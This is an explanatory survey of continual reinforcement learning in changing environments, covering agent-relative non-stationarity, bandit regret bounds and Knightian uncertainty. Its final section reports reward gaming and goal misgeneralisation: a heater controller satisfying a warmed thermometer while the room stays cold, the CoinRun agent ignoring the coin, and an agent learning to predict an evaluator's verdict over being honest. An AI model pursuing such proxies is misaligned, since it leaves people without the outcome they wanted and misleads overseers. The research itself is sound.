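$$d_{t+1} = (d_t + 1) \bmod 360, \qquad p_t = z_t(10 + 2T_t) + (1 - z_t)(80 - 2T_t)$$

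hold on every day of every year, and nothing in the equations changes.

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) shows that a decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on the time $t$ can be redescribed as one with fixed rules. If $t$ is included in a larger state $\hat{s} = [s, t]$, both become fixed functions of that state and the action. The agent does not observe $t$, so it sees only part of the state, which makes the process partially observable. *Forager* (2026), a test environment for continual learning, likewise treats rewards that switch at regular intervals as a form of partial observability, because the agent cannot see what drives the switching. Conversely, a partially observable process with fixed rules can be redescribed as one whose rules change over time.

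Groups of learning agents are a less artificial case. If all the others keep to their policies, a single agent faces a fixed environment. Once the others start learning, the same action has different results from week to week, although the rules of the game are the same. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that an agent's imperfect perception can also make an environment non-stationary for it while the underlying physics stays the same.

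The objection is therefore formally correct, but the rewriting may not help the agent. The day counter is useful because its values recur, so last winter's prices are a guide to this winter's. Time itself never recurs, so if the rules can change arbitrarily, the "fixed law" over $[s, t]$ is just a list of what happens at each moment. Khetarpal and colleagues call such a process unwieldy to solve even after the rewriting.

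### Stable parts and changing wholes

Xu and Ren's artificial world contains both a fixed law and changing causal relations. To generate it, one scatters positive and negative entities in space and sets how each pair interacts, for instance with a differential equation that has random coefficients. Entities then combine into wholes, which also interact. The agent's sensors have limited resolution, just as a retina registers its surroundings but not every atom.

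Suppose that in one such world, entities of the same sign repel each other and entities of opposite sign attract, all with equal strength. A clump of three positive entities and one negative one repels a distant positive entity. If the clump picks up three more negative entities, it attracts the distant entity instead. An agent with coarse sensors sees the clump as a single object whose effect on the distant entity has reversed, although every pair of entities still interacts as before.

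The blob's composition is another hidden variable, but an agent that cannot sense the composition cannot use a description that includes it. Whether causal relations change depends on the level of description, and the agent's sensors limit the levels it can work at.

Xu and Ren leave the formal details to later work. They do not make clear whether the higher-level changes in their generated world follow from the fixed interactions, as weather follows from the motion of air, or whether a developer has to add them separately. Only the first case is an example of a world with an entirely fixed law that becomes open at the level its agents can see.

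An agent can also use memory to make up for coarse sensors. Once it has seen the blob repel something, it can infer that the blob is mostly positive and remember this.

### Non-stationary for one agent, stationary for another

Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define non-stationarity relative to an agent. The environment produces an observation $X_t$ at each step, and all the observations so far form the history $H_t$. The agent keeps only an *agent state* $U_t$, which it computes from its previous state and the latest observation:

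$$U_t = \pi(U_{t-1}, X_t), \qquad \mathbb{I}(H_t; U_t) \le c.$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The agent's *capacity* $c$ is thus the most information about the past that its state can hold. An environment is non-stationary with respect to the agent if

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \, \mathbb{I}(X_{t+1};\, X_{t+2:\infty} \mid U_t) > 0.$$

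$X_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $X_{t+2:\infty}$ is everything after it. The condition "$\mid U_t$" means that only information missing from the agent's state counts. The limit superior is above zero if this information does not shrink to zero. In that case, however long the agent has been running, there will be later steps at which the next observation gives it new information about the future.

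An unlimited agent keeps its whole history, so $U_t = H_t$. An environment can be stationary for this agent and non-stationary for every limited one. One example is a coin whose chance of heads is fixed but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. For the unlimited agent, the first toss carries 0.28 bits of information about the later ones. After 1,000 tosses, one more toss carries about 0.0007 bits, and the amount keeps shrinking towards zero.

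An agent might keep only the latest toss as its entire state. If that toss was heads, the next one has a 2/3 probability of being heads and carries about 0.20 bits of information about later tosses. The agent then overwrites its state, so every toss after that also carries about 0.20 bits. A larger memory lowers this figure, but no finite memory brings it to zero, because storing the exact probability of heads would take infinitely many bits.

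The coin example also shows that the definition is easy to meet, since nothing about the coin changes and the limited agent gains nothing by updating. The first toss is as good a guide as the latest, so an agent that memorised the first toss and then stopped learning would predict equally well. Kumar and colleagues recognise that this can happen when every part of the history is equally informative about the future. They therefore add that, in a good test environment, the best agent of any given finite capacity should never stop taking in new information.

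Relearning does help with seasonal electricity prices, at least for a small agent. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a market with two seasons, where a large agent eventually learns both patterns and stops changing. An agent with room for only one pattern does best to relearn the current one each season, much as people may relearn every year how to fill in the same tax form. With the made-up prices above, an agent that kept the summer line all year would predict 20 euros on a 5-degree winter day, when the price is 70. If it relearns, it needs only two winter days with different temperatures to find the new line.

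*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that even when the problem is fixed, an algorithm that keeps adjusting can do better than any that settles on one solution. The paper demonstrated this in a small constructed problem and then in a larger one, computer Go.

Many existing tests contain a different kind of change. In Permuted MNIST, an agent classifies images of handwritten digits, and from time to time the tester shuffles the pixels in a new way. Each new shuffle adds information that was not in the history, so the environment is non-stationary even for an agent that remembers everything. Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue that environments which are non-stationary only for limited agents represent the real world better. But people meet both kinds. The level crossing on the commuter's route is more like a new shuffle, because no record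 of past journeys contained it.

### A fixed rule behind a narrow window

Kumar and colleagues use Rule 110 to illustrate a world that is too big for any limited agent. Rule 110 acts on a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value is looked up in a table of eight entries that never changes, using only the current values of the cell and its two neighbours. With an infinite row, this simple rule can carry out any computation that a computer can.

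The agent sees only a strip of the row. Suppose the leftmost visible cell and the cell to its right are both 1. At the next step, the leftmost cell will be 1 if its hidden neighbour is 0, and 0 if its hidden neighbour is 1. The same visible pattern can therefore lead to different results, even though the rule is fixed and involves no chance.

The experiment used a row of 32 cells joined in a ring, and the agent saw a strip of 16. Hidden cells can affect the strip from both edges, reaching one cell further in at each step. After one step they can affect only the two edge cells, but after eight steps they can affect all 16 visible cells. The ring started from the number 1 in binary, ran for 100 steps, restarted from 2, and so on. Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks of various sizes to predict the strip up to 16 steps ahead.

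At the longer horizons, doubling a network's size roughly halved its error. This is the desired pattern for a big world, where the lowest possible error falls as $1/c^k$ with capacity $c$, for some positive $k$, so extra capacity keeps reducing the error. Some networks also gradually lost the ability to learn unless a penalty kept their weights close to the starting values.

However, a ring of 32 cells is not a big world. It has a finite number of states and the starting patterns follow a simple order, so an agent with enough memory could learn all of it. Only the infinite row could be more than any limited agent can learn, and the support for this is a theoretical argument. The networks also received only the current strip and no history, so part of their error may come from missing input, which a larger network would not fix.

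### Agents that are part of their environment

In these definitions, the agent is limited because someone has set a value for $c$, but an agent's place in the world may already limit it. *Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) starts from the observation that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of that environment and think through every possible course of action. An agent that is part of the environment cannot do this in any straightforward way, because a model of everything would have to include a model of the agent as large as the agent itself.

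Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Under the big world hypothesis, the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adapting instead. Their environment is unbounded, follows the same local rule everywhere and can run any computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours.

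The agent is a program running in a finite patch of this environment, and it receives observations through the cells around the patch. Since the patch has finitely many possible states, the agent can never produce every behaviour. A larger patch allows more behaviours, but it is still a finite part of an unbounded world.

To measure how well such an agent keeps adapting, they define its *interactivity* as

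$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. An agent that always repeats one action scores low, because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past does not help to predict its future.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so the researchers approximate it with two copies of a predictor that forecasts the agent's behaviour. One copy is frozen and the other keeps learning. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the squared errors are 1, 4 and 9 for the frozen copy and 1, 1 and 1 for the learning copy, the score is 14 − 3 = 11.

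Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent seeking to maximise this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. Part of the second result follows directly from the choice of measure, because if the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping a house at 20 °C, loses anything by stopping. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the claim that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation is speculative and philosophical.

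The experiment has no outside world. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chooses the next one. The policy, a neural network, learns to produce actions that the learning predictor can predict but the frozen one cannot. With linear layers, the agent sustained its interactivity by producing waves that kept changing. With ReLU layers, a common nonlinear type that sets negative values to zero, its interactivity collapsed and its actions had no predictable structure. Adding linear layers raised interactivity considerably, and making them wider raised it slightly.

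A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so its advantage probably lies in how well it keeps learning. The networks had at most four layers, but the training method looks ten steps ahead and works through all the updates on the way, which makes a four-layer network effectively 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could partly explain why the nonlinear networks failed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about nonlinear networks in general.

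### Hidden causes that an agent can and cannot recover

A small amount of memory is sometimes enough to capture everything that matters about a hidden cause. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies environments that change once, irreversibly, after a particular sequence of events. In its medical example, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares with four gene sites and a medicine. At first, a patient's symptoms get worse with 75% probability at each step. After the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, possibly with other visits in between, the symptoms improve with 75% probability instead. The agent can see the symptoms but not whether this change has happened.

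An *automaton*, here a finite-state machine, can track the sequence. It needs five states, from "no progress yet" to "sequence complete". Adding the automaton's state to what the agent observes makes the rules fixed, as the day counter did for electricity prices.

The agent has to learn this automaton from experience. It starts with a single-state automaton and assumes that the first phase never ends. Whenever an episode contradicts the current automaton, a solver finds the smallest one that fits every contradicting episode so far. The contradictions come from markers, which are events that can occur in only one phase. A rise in symptoms can occur only in the first phase, and a recovery without medicine only in the second.

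Corazza and colleagues prove that the agent will almost surely learn an automaton that gives the right phase for every history that can occur. The proof assumes that the markers are reliable, each wrong automaton conflicts with some possible episode, and the agent keeps exploring in long enough episodes. In tests, the method found the correct automaton and did as well as an agent that knew the cause from the start. Standard Q-learning, which has no memory of the sequence, stayed in the first phase in 58% of the test episodes.

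This success depends on prior knowledge, because someone has to tell the agent which events are markers. It also depends on capacity, since an agent with only four memory states would confuse two stages of the sequence. More generally, as Lewandowski and colleagues note, an automaton with n states cannot represent a pattern whose period is longer than n. If the rules switch every 101 steps and nothing else signals the switch, a deterministic agent with 100 internal states cannot count far enough to predict it, even though the switch is regular.

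### Openness as a relation

The definition of openness can be defended against the objection only if openness is a relation between a world, a description of it and an agent's capacity. Goel (2024), in *Towards building Autonomous AI Agents and Robots for Open World Environments*, similarly calls novelty "inherently agent-relative". A space telescope may be novel for a layperson but not for an astronomer who uses it routinely. Xu's 2024 definition also fits this reading because it includes limited resources and a limited area of experience.

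Kumar and colleagues' formula covers only the prediction of observations, so it misses part of the relation. If an electrician disconnects a switch that nobody ever presses, every observation stays the same, but pressing the switch would now have a different effect. A causal version must therefore include interventions. In that version, an environment is open for an agent if new problems keep arriving and the effects of the agent's possible actions on the variables it can observe keep changing in ways that it cannot reduce to a fixed rule with the memory it has.

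Under a relational definition, weakening the agent is also an easy way to make an environment open. To an agent with a small enough memory, even the two-season electricity market keeps changing unpredictably. Coping with such change is weak evidence of intelligence if a slightly larger memory would have removed the change. To compare two agents fairly, researchers therefore have to give them the same world and observations and take their capacities into account.

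As with the lamp room, a developer could write out the electricity market's rules in a minute, no matter how unsettled the market looks to a small agent. A test environment must therefore also be open for the developer, who has notes, computers and far more capacity than the agent.

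## Why learning methods built for a fixed task fail

When developers can write out or simulate an environment's rules, they usually train an agent until it stops improving, freeze its policy and deploy it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix". Researchers built the backgammon program TD-Gammon, AlphaGo and a controller for stratospheric balloons this way. Their environments were stationary or easy to simulate, or the agent worked in them too briefly for much to change.

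Sometimes a fixed policy is all an agent needs. A program has already solved checkers completely, so further learning could not improve its results.

### What the fixed-task assumptions provide

A method that trains an agent and then stops updating its policy assumes that the environment has one reward rule and one transition rule, that the agent will operate in the conditions it trained in, and that a best policy exists.

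If the reward rule never changes, every past reward is equally good evidence about the next one. For an option that gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average over 100 rewards has a standard error of 0.05, and an average over 10,000 has a standard error of 0.005. The agent can therefore explore less as its estimates improve. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) recount in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that in bandit problems, the agent's regret (the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option) over $T$ rounds need only grow as $\log T$ if the options clearly differ, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if they may be arbitrarily close. Either way, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. If the reward rule changes, this guarantee no longer holds, and averaging over many old rewards gives a precise estimate of a value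 that is out of date.

A constant transition rule extends the benefit to sequences of actions. The value $V^*$ of a state under the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

An agent that knows $R$ and $P$ can start from any guess for $V^*$, put it into the right-hand side and use the result as its next guess. Each repetition multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 repetitions. There are also strong guarantees when the agent has to learn $R$ and $P$. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the regret problem as solved for processes that have finitely many states and actions and restart each episode under the same rules. But if $P$ or $R$ changes, so does $V^*$, and the agent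 is still converging on the old $V^*$.

If an agent trains and works in the same conditions, its developer can stop the learning and trust the test results. The average reward over 1,000 test episodes is then a good estimate of the reward the agent will get in use. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) point out that this estimate requires a world that can be reset. A taxi firm, for example, cannot rerun last Friday evening with different drivers assigned to the same passengers.

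Finally, Bowling and Elelimy argue that assuming an optimal policy exists contradicts the aim of continual learning, since an agent that found this policy would have no reason to go on learning. They add that the assumptions support one another, because a researcher who wants a finished policy will choose a formalism in which an optimal policy exists, and then choose test environments that fit the formalism.

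An agent's own actions can also make the conditions it works in differ from those it was trained on. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the driver moves, which changes the choices available for the next passenger. In 2021 Lyft introduced a matching system that kept learning from the results of its assignments. Behdin and colleagues report that it brought in over $30 million in additional revenue a year. They do not report a comparison with the same system with its learning switched off, so some of the gain may come from a better starting model.

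### A payoff that drops after 1,000 rounds

Suppose option A pays 1 with 60% probability for the first 1,000 rounds and with 20% probability after that, and otherwise pays 0. Option B always pays 0.4, and the learner knows this. The learner plays A as long as its estimate of A's expected payoff is above 0.4.

One learner averages all the payoffs it has received from A. After 1,000 rounds its estimate is about 0.6, and after $n$ further rounds it is, in expectation,

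$$\frac{600 + 0.2n}{1000 + n}.$$

This falls to 0.4 only at $n = 1000$, so the learner plays the worse option for about 1,000 rounds and loses 0.2 in each, or 200 in total.

Another learner moves its estimate $Q$ a tenth of the way towards each new payoff $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1\,(r - Q).$$

After the drop, its expected estimate is $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^n$, which is below 0.4 after 7 rounds. It loses only about 1.4.

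The two learners differ only in their step size, which for averaging is $1/n$ at the $n$th payoff. In a fixed environment, the standard conditions for an estimate to converge on the true value are that the steps add up to infinity, so the learner can correct any initial error, and that their squares have a finite sum, so the effect of noise shrinks to zero. Steps of $1/n$ meet both conditions, but a constant step of 0.1 fails the second. The shrinking steps that let the average converge also make it slow to respond when A changes.

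The drawback of the constant step is noise in the estimate. If each payoff has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the step is $\alpha$, the estimate's standard deviation settles at $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. While A's average payoff is 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.49.

| Step size | Rounds to abandon A after the drop | Reward lost | Standard deviation before the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
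| 0.1 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 14 | 0.035 |
| $1/n$ (averaging) | 1,000 | 200 | 0.015 |

At a step of 0.1, four zero payoffs in a row lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.39. A dip below 0.4 is almost certain during the 1,000 good rounds. The learner then switches to B and never corrects its estimate of A, because it receives no more payoffs from A. If this happens at round 200, it loses 0.2 in each of the remaining 800 good rounds, or 160 in total. The fast learner can lose almost as much by abandoning A too early as the slow learner loses by staying with A too long.

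A step of 0.01 looks like a good compromise only because A changes once. Suppose A switched between 0.6 and 0.2 every 50 rounds. Even if the learner could see A's payoffs while playing B, its expected estimate of A would be on the wrong side of 0.4 for about 22 of every 50 rounds. How fast an agent should learn depends on how fast the environment changes, which the agent usually does not know.

#### Options the learner no longer tries

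A learner also has to keep checking options it has abandoned, because they may improve. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the learner loses reward by checking even when payoffs contain no noise. Suppose option A gives a reward of exactly 0.2, option B gives exactly 0.4, and A may jump to 0.6 at some point in 10,000 rounds. If the learner tries A every 100 rounds, it loses at most 20 from the checks, and it misses the improvement for at most about 100 rounds, which loses another 20. If it never checks, it could lose almost 2,000. If A never improves, the learner gains nothing from checking.

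Methods built for a fixed task usually explore less as they learn. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) tested such an agent on a grid of 81 squares where the goal moved between opposite corners every 300 episodes. After the first move, standard Q-learning took 256 episodes on average to settle on a good route again. After the second and third, it did not settle within the 300 episodes. A version that explored more after detecting a change needed 136, 175 and 168 episodes after the three moves. The standard agent had trouble because it had largely stopped exploring. Its step size was constant at 0.1, so it was not averaging over too long a past.

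When an agent stores what it learns in a neural network, learning about one regime can also overwrite what it learned about another. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* traces this to training methods that assume all the data come from one distribution. If the agent draws many samples from one task before the task changes, its updates become biased towards that task.

### How regret grows with the amount of change

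Besbes and colleagues measure how much an environment changes by adding up the largest change in any option's mean payoff from each round to the next. With $K$ options whose mean payoffs at round $t$ are $\mu_t^k$, they assume

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left| \mu_t^k - \mu_{t+1}^k \right| \le V_T$$

and call $V_T$ the *variation budget*. The drop in option A uses 0.4 of the budget, whether it happens at once or over hundreds of rounds.

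They then ask how small a method can keep its regret in the worst case within the budget, compared with always playing the option that is best at that moment. Apart from constants and a factor logarithmic in $K$, the answer is

$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

A simplified version of the argument shows where the exponents come from. Divide the $T$ rounds into blocks of length $\Delta$. In each block, one option chosen at random has an expected reward $\varepsilon$ higher than the others. Telling a difference of $\varepsilon$ from noise takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so if $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, the block ends at about the time the learner could identify the best option. The learner loses about $\varepsilon\Delta = \sqrt{\Delta}$ per block, or $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ in total. The changes between blocks use about $(T/\Delta)\,\varepsilon = T/\Delta^{3/2}$ of the variation budget $V_T$.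 Setting this amount equal to $V_T$ gives $\Delta = (T/V_T)^{2/3}$ and a regret of about $V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}$.

For a million rounds and a budget of 1, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the best option's advantage is 0.01. Ignoring constants, the regret is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for a fixed environment. The average regret per round still shrinks as the number of rounds $T$ grows, but more slowly than in a fixed environment.

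If the total change grows in proportion to time, the average loss no longer shrinks to zero. With a change budget of 0.001 per round, each block lasts 100 rounds however long the learner has run, and the learner loses about 0.1 per round. By the time it has learned which option is best, the block is over, and the best option in the next block is unrelated to the previous one. Similarly, *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) finds that regret must grow linearly in optimisation problems without any regularity over time.

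This limit applies to the worst case, because the variation budget measures how much the environment changes but not how predictably. If the best option alternated every 100 rounds, these changes could use as much of the budget as the random blocks do, but a learner that noticed the pattern could switch in advance.

Within the limit, simple methods do about as well as possible. Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that a learner can achieve the best possible growth rate by resetting periodically, using only a window of recent payoffs, or giving older payoffs less weight. The learner with a step of 0.1 also gives older payoffs less weight, but the guarantee holds only if the rate of forgetting suits the budget.

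Besbes and colleagues also simulated a method that resets at regular intervals. With a fixed budget, its regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When the budget grew as $\sqrt{T}$, the exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. Their longest runs had only 40,000 rounds, which may be too short for the predicted rate to appear.

### Changing decision processes

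In a Markov decision process, both the rewards and the transition rule can change. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, RestartQ-UCB, whose regret bound also grows as the cube root of total change times $T^{2/3}$. At scheduled times, RestartQ-UCB discards everything it has learned. In the paper's tests, keeping part of the old knowledge or restarting only when it seemed worthwhile reduced regret by up to 91%. Two methods can therefore perform very differently in practice even if there is no theoretical reason to prefer one.

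Guarantees are weaker for methods that adjust a policy directly. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound that grows as $\Delta_T^{1/6} T^{5/6}$, where $\Delta_T$ is the total change in rewards and transition probabilities. The paper obtains the same rate even if the agent does not know $\Delta_T$ beforehand. Over a million steps, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$. But this is an upper bound for one type of algorithm, so a better analysis or method might lower it.

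When changes are abrupt, their number matters more than their size. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, prove that with $N$ changes in $T$ episodes, no method can guarantee a regret below the order of

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N T},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. If a change comes every 100 episodes, then $N = T/100$ and the bound is proportional to $T$. Their own method, which restarts when it detects a change, matches the bound apart from logarithmic factors, without knowing $N$. It needs the changes to be far enough apart and the agent to be able to reach the places where they occur.

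Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the proof behind MASTER, until then the leading method that needed no advance knowledge of the changes. The proof conditioned on an event that alters the probabilities of certain other random events, but treated those probabilities as unchanged. They calculate that in their simplest test settings, MASTER's change detector could not trigger until after more than $10^{19}$ episodes. Even a correct guarantee might therefore have been no use to an agent that runs for a limited time.

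#### Gradual change that comes back

Learning faster does not always help when the environment keeps changing. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained simulated bodies to walk or run while their mass drifted up and down along a noisy wave. Methods that protected existing knowledge did better than methods that reset part of the network to make it learn faster. The same was true in a navigation task where the floor's slipperiness rose and fell.

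Their best method stored several copies of what it had learned and linked them in a chain. The first copy changed quickly, and each later copy changed more slowly and pulled the one before it back towards older values. This kind of agent does not have to learn at a single speed. Larger versions of the simpler networks did not match it, so the advantage did not come from having more parameters.

In these environments old conditions return, so old knowledge becomes useful again. The best method also helped when the mass varied randomly, without a regular period, but that random process tends to return to its average. The results therefore do not show that stability would help after a permanent change. Chua and colleagues also measured how well the agents performed but not how readily they could learn something new.

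### Uncertainty without known probabilities

The bounds for changing environments still require much of the environment to stay fixed. Besbes and colleagues allow the payoffs to change, but only within the range from 0 to 1, and the list of options stays the same. The decision processes also keep the same states and actions. Like the meta-causal models, none of them can include a new variable, such as the commuter's train timetable.

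Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that this reflects a gap in machine learning as a whole. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A casino faces risk at the roulette table. Uncertainty in Knight's sense is now called *Knightian uncertainty*, and Lehman and colleagues take an example of it from John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel was invented, nobody could have given a probability that someone would invent it, because describing that event would have meant inventing the wheel.

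They hold that the formalism of reinforcement learning rules out such events by assuming that the agent will work in the environment it trained in. Optimising under this assumption may make an agent more fragile, because training rewards the agent for relying on it. Suppose a training simulator for airline pilots never closes an airport. The best policy in the simulator is to carry just enough fuel to reach the destination, since extra fuel adds weight and is never useful. An agent that optimises more thoroughly in this simulator will carry less reserve fuel on a real flight.

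In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) propose games in which the transition rule, the rewards and even the sets of actions and observations can change abruptly. For example, a rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game. Their further condition that the agent does not know which games are possible separates Knightian uncertainty from risk. The definition would be insufficient without it, because a designer could still attach a probability to every possible rule change.

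The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction and held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. An agent can assign, say, 5% to "something I have not thought of", and that may be enough to justify carrying extra fuel or leaving for work early. But the commuter who does this still doesn't know that the delays depend on the train timetable, and so doesn't know how to avoid them.

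### Whether enough variety in training covers the unknown

A practical reply to Lehman and colleagues is that developers can train an agent on so many different environments that a new one will rarely be entirely unfamiliar. For example, if training included thousands of chess variants with randomly chosen moves for each piece, a game with Samothrakis and colleagues' rook, which moves like a bishop, would be just another variant. Lehman and colleagues' example of a self-driving car trained only in the United States and then sent to Britain is no stronger against this reply, because any developer can foresee driving on the left.

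Variety in training can also greatly reduce the experience an agent needs afterwards. Behdin and colleagues cite work on robot grasping that cut the number of real-world samples needed from 580,000 to 5,000. They argue that such methods still assume training can fully prepare a robot for real conditions, although robots continue to wear out and meet new conditions in use.

Lehman and colleagues object that training on varied tasks still assumes a closed world, made up of a fixed distribution of tasks instead of a single task. In *meta-learning*, an agent trains on many tasks drawn from some distribution so that it can learn a new one quickly. The best agent works out which kind of task it faces and then carries out a solution it has practised on similar tasks. Its training does not reward it for solving kinds of problems that the developer left out.

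They acknowledge that scale has made large models surprisingly capable and that the failures of current models keep changing, so a list of present failures cannot settle the matter. Their stronger point is that more data of the kinds developers can think of does not guarantee that a model will handle other kinds.

A more theoretical reply is that an agent could start with a prior broad enough to give some probability to every environment it might meet. There is a good mathematical argument for this. If the prior gives the true environment a probability $w$, then the total extra prediction error of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, compared with one that knew the truth from the start, is at most

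$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

bits, when error is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Even if $w$ is one in a million, this is only about 20 bits over the agent's entire life.

However, an agent can fail many times even when its prediction error is only a few bits. Suppose someone changes the code of a four-digit lock. A prior that gives each of the 10,000 codes the same probability includes the new one, and the bound on prediction error is only 13.3 bits. But the agent will need about 5,000 attempts on average to open the lock. A broad prior ensures that the agent can eventually learn the truth, but the agent will act well sooner if its prior is narrow and happens to favour the right codes. An agent with limited memory cannot keep every hypothesis, so it may discard the true one before the evidence for it arrives.

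Some mistakes also prevent further learning. Lehman and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. It then finds an unknown species whose features resemble those of edible ones. A classifier may label it edible, but an agent that recognises the species as new and has other food should leave it alone.

Lehman and colleagues look to evolution for a method that does not require listing the possibilities in advance. Evolution produces many different organisms, and conditions that nobody foresaw eliminate those poorly suited to them. The European zebra mussel, for example, spread rapidly after ships carried it to the Great Lakes of North America. But the mussel was chosen as an example after it had succeeded, and species that died on arrival attract less notice. Evolution can also continue after most kinds of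 organism die out, whereas an agent that exists in a single copy has no others to replace it. Such an agent has to protect itself against unforeseen conditions during its own lifetime, for instance by keeping reserves and preferring actions it can undo.

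## Why a goal learned in one setting can fail in another

Reserves and reversible actions help an agent keep working when conditions change, but they don't ensure that it still does what people wanted. A task description relies on causal relations, just as a plan does. Suppose the program that heats the house earns reward for keeping a thermometer reading at 20 °C. The owner chose the reading because it depends on the air temperature. If a lamp is then placed beside the thermometer and warms it by 6 degrees, the program will hold the room at 14 °C. It will control the heater as skilfully as before and earn its full reward, but the room will be too cold for the owner.

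The reward here is based on a *proxy*, a feature that tracks what people want only as long as some relation holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this *goal misspecification* and distinguishes it from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns the wrong general lesson from its training. Misgeneralisation can happen even if the reward is based on exactly the right thing.

### The CoinRun experiment

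*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated goal misgeneralisation with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generated training levels with widely varying layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was at a random place that the agent could reach.

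When the coin was moved, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In training, reaching the end had caused the agent to touch the coin, and touching the coin had caused the reward. Moving the coin removed the first causal relation but not the second. The agent could still jump and dodge because the mechanisms behind those skills hadn't changed.

The success rate alone would have hidden much of this failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it. It mostly collected coins that happened to lie on its way.

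Langosco and colleagues also tested which proxy the agent had learned, since "move right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's moves are chosen by one network, the actor, which had learned to move right. A second network trained with it, the critic, estimates future reward and had learned the other proxy. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

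In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key let it open another chest. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent that learns from an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict rather than to be honest, even if every verdict during training was correct.

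### Losing the goal or losing the ability

An agent that reaches the wrong place may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be unable to find its way. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of the agent's path $\tau$ under a mixture of goal-seeking agents, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, with its probability under a mixture of "devices", $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, which are policies that need not pursue a goal. If the test reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average, the agent is still capable but is pursuing the wrong goal.

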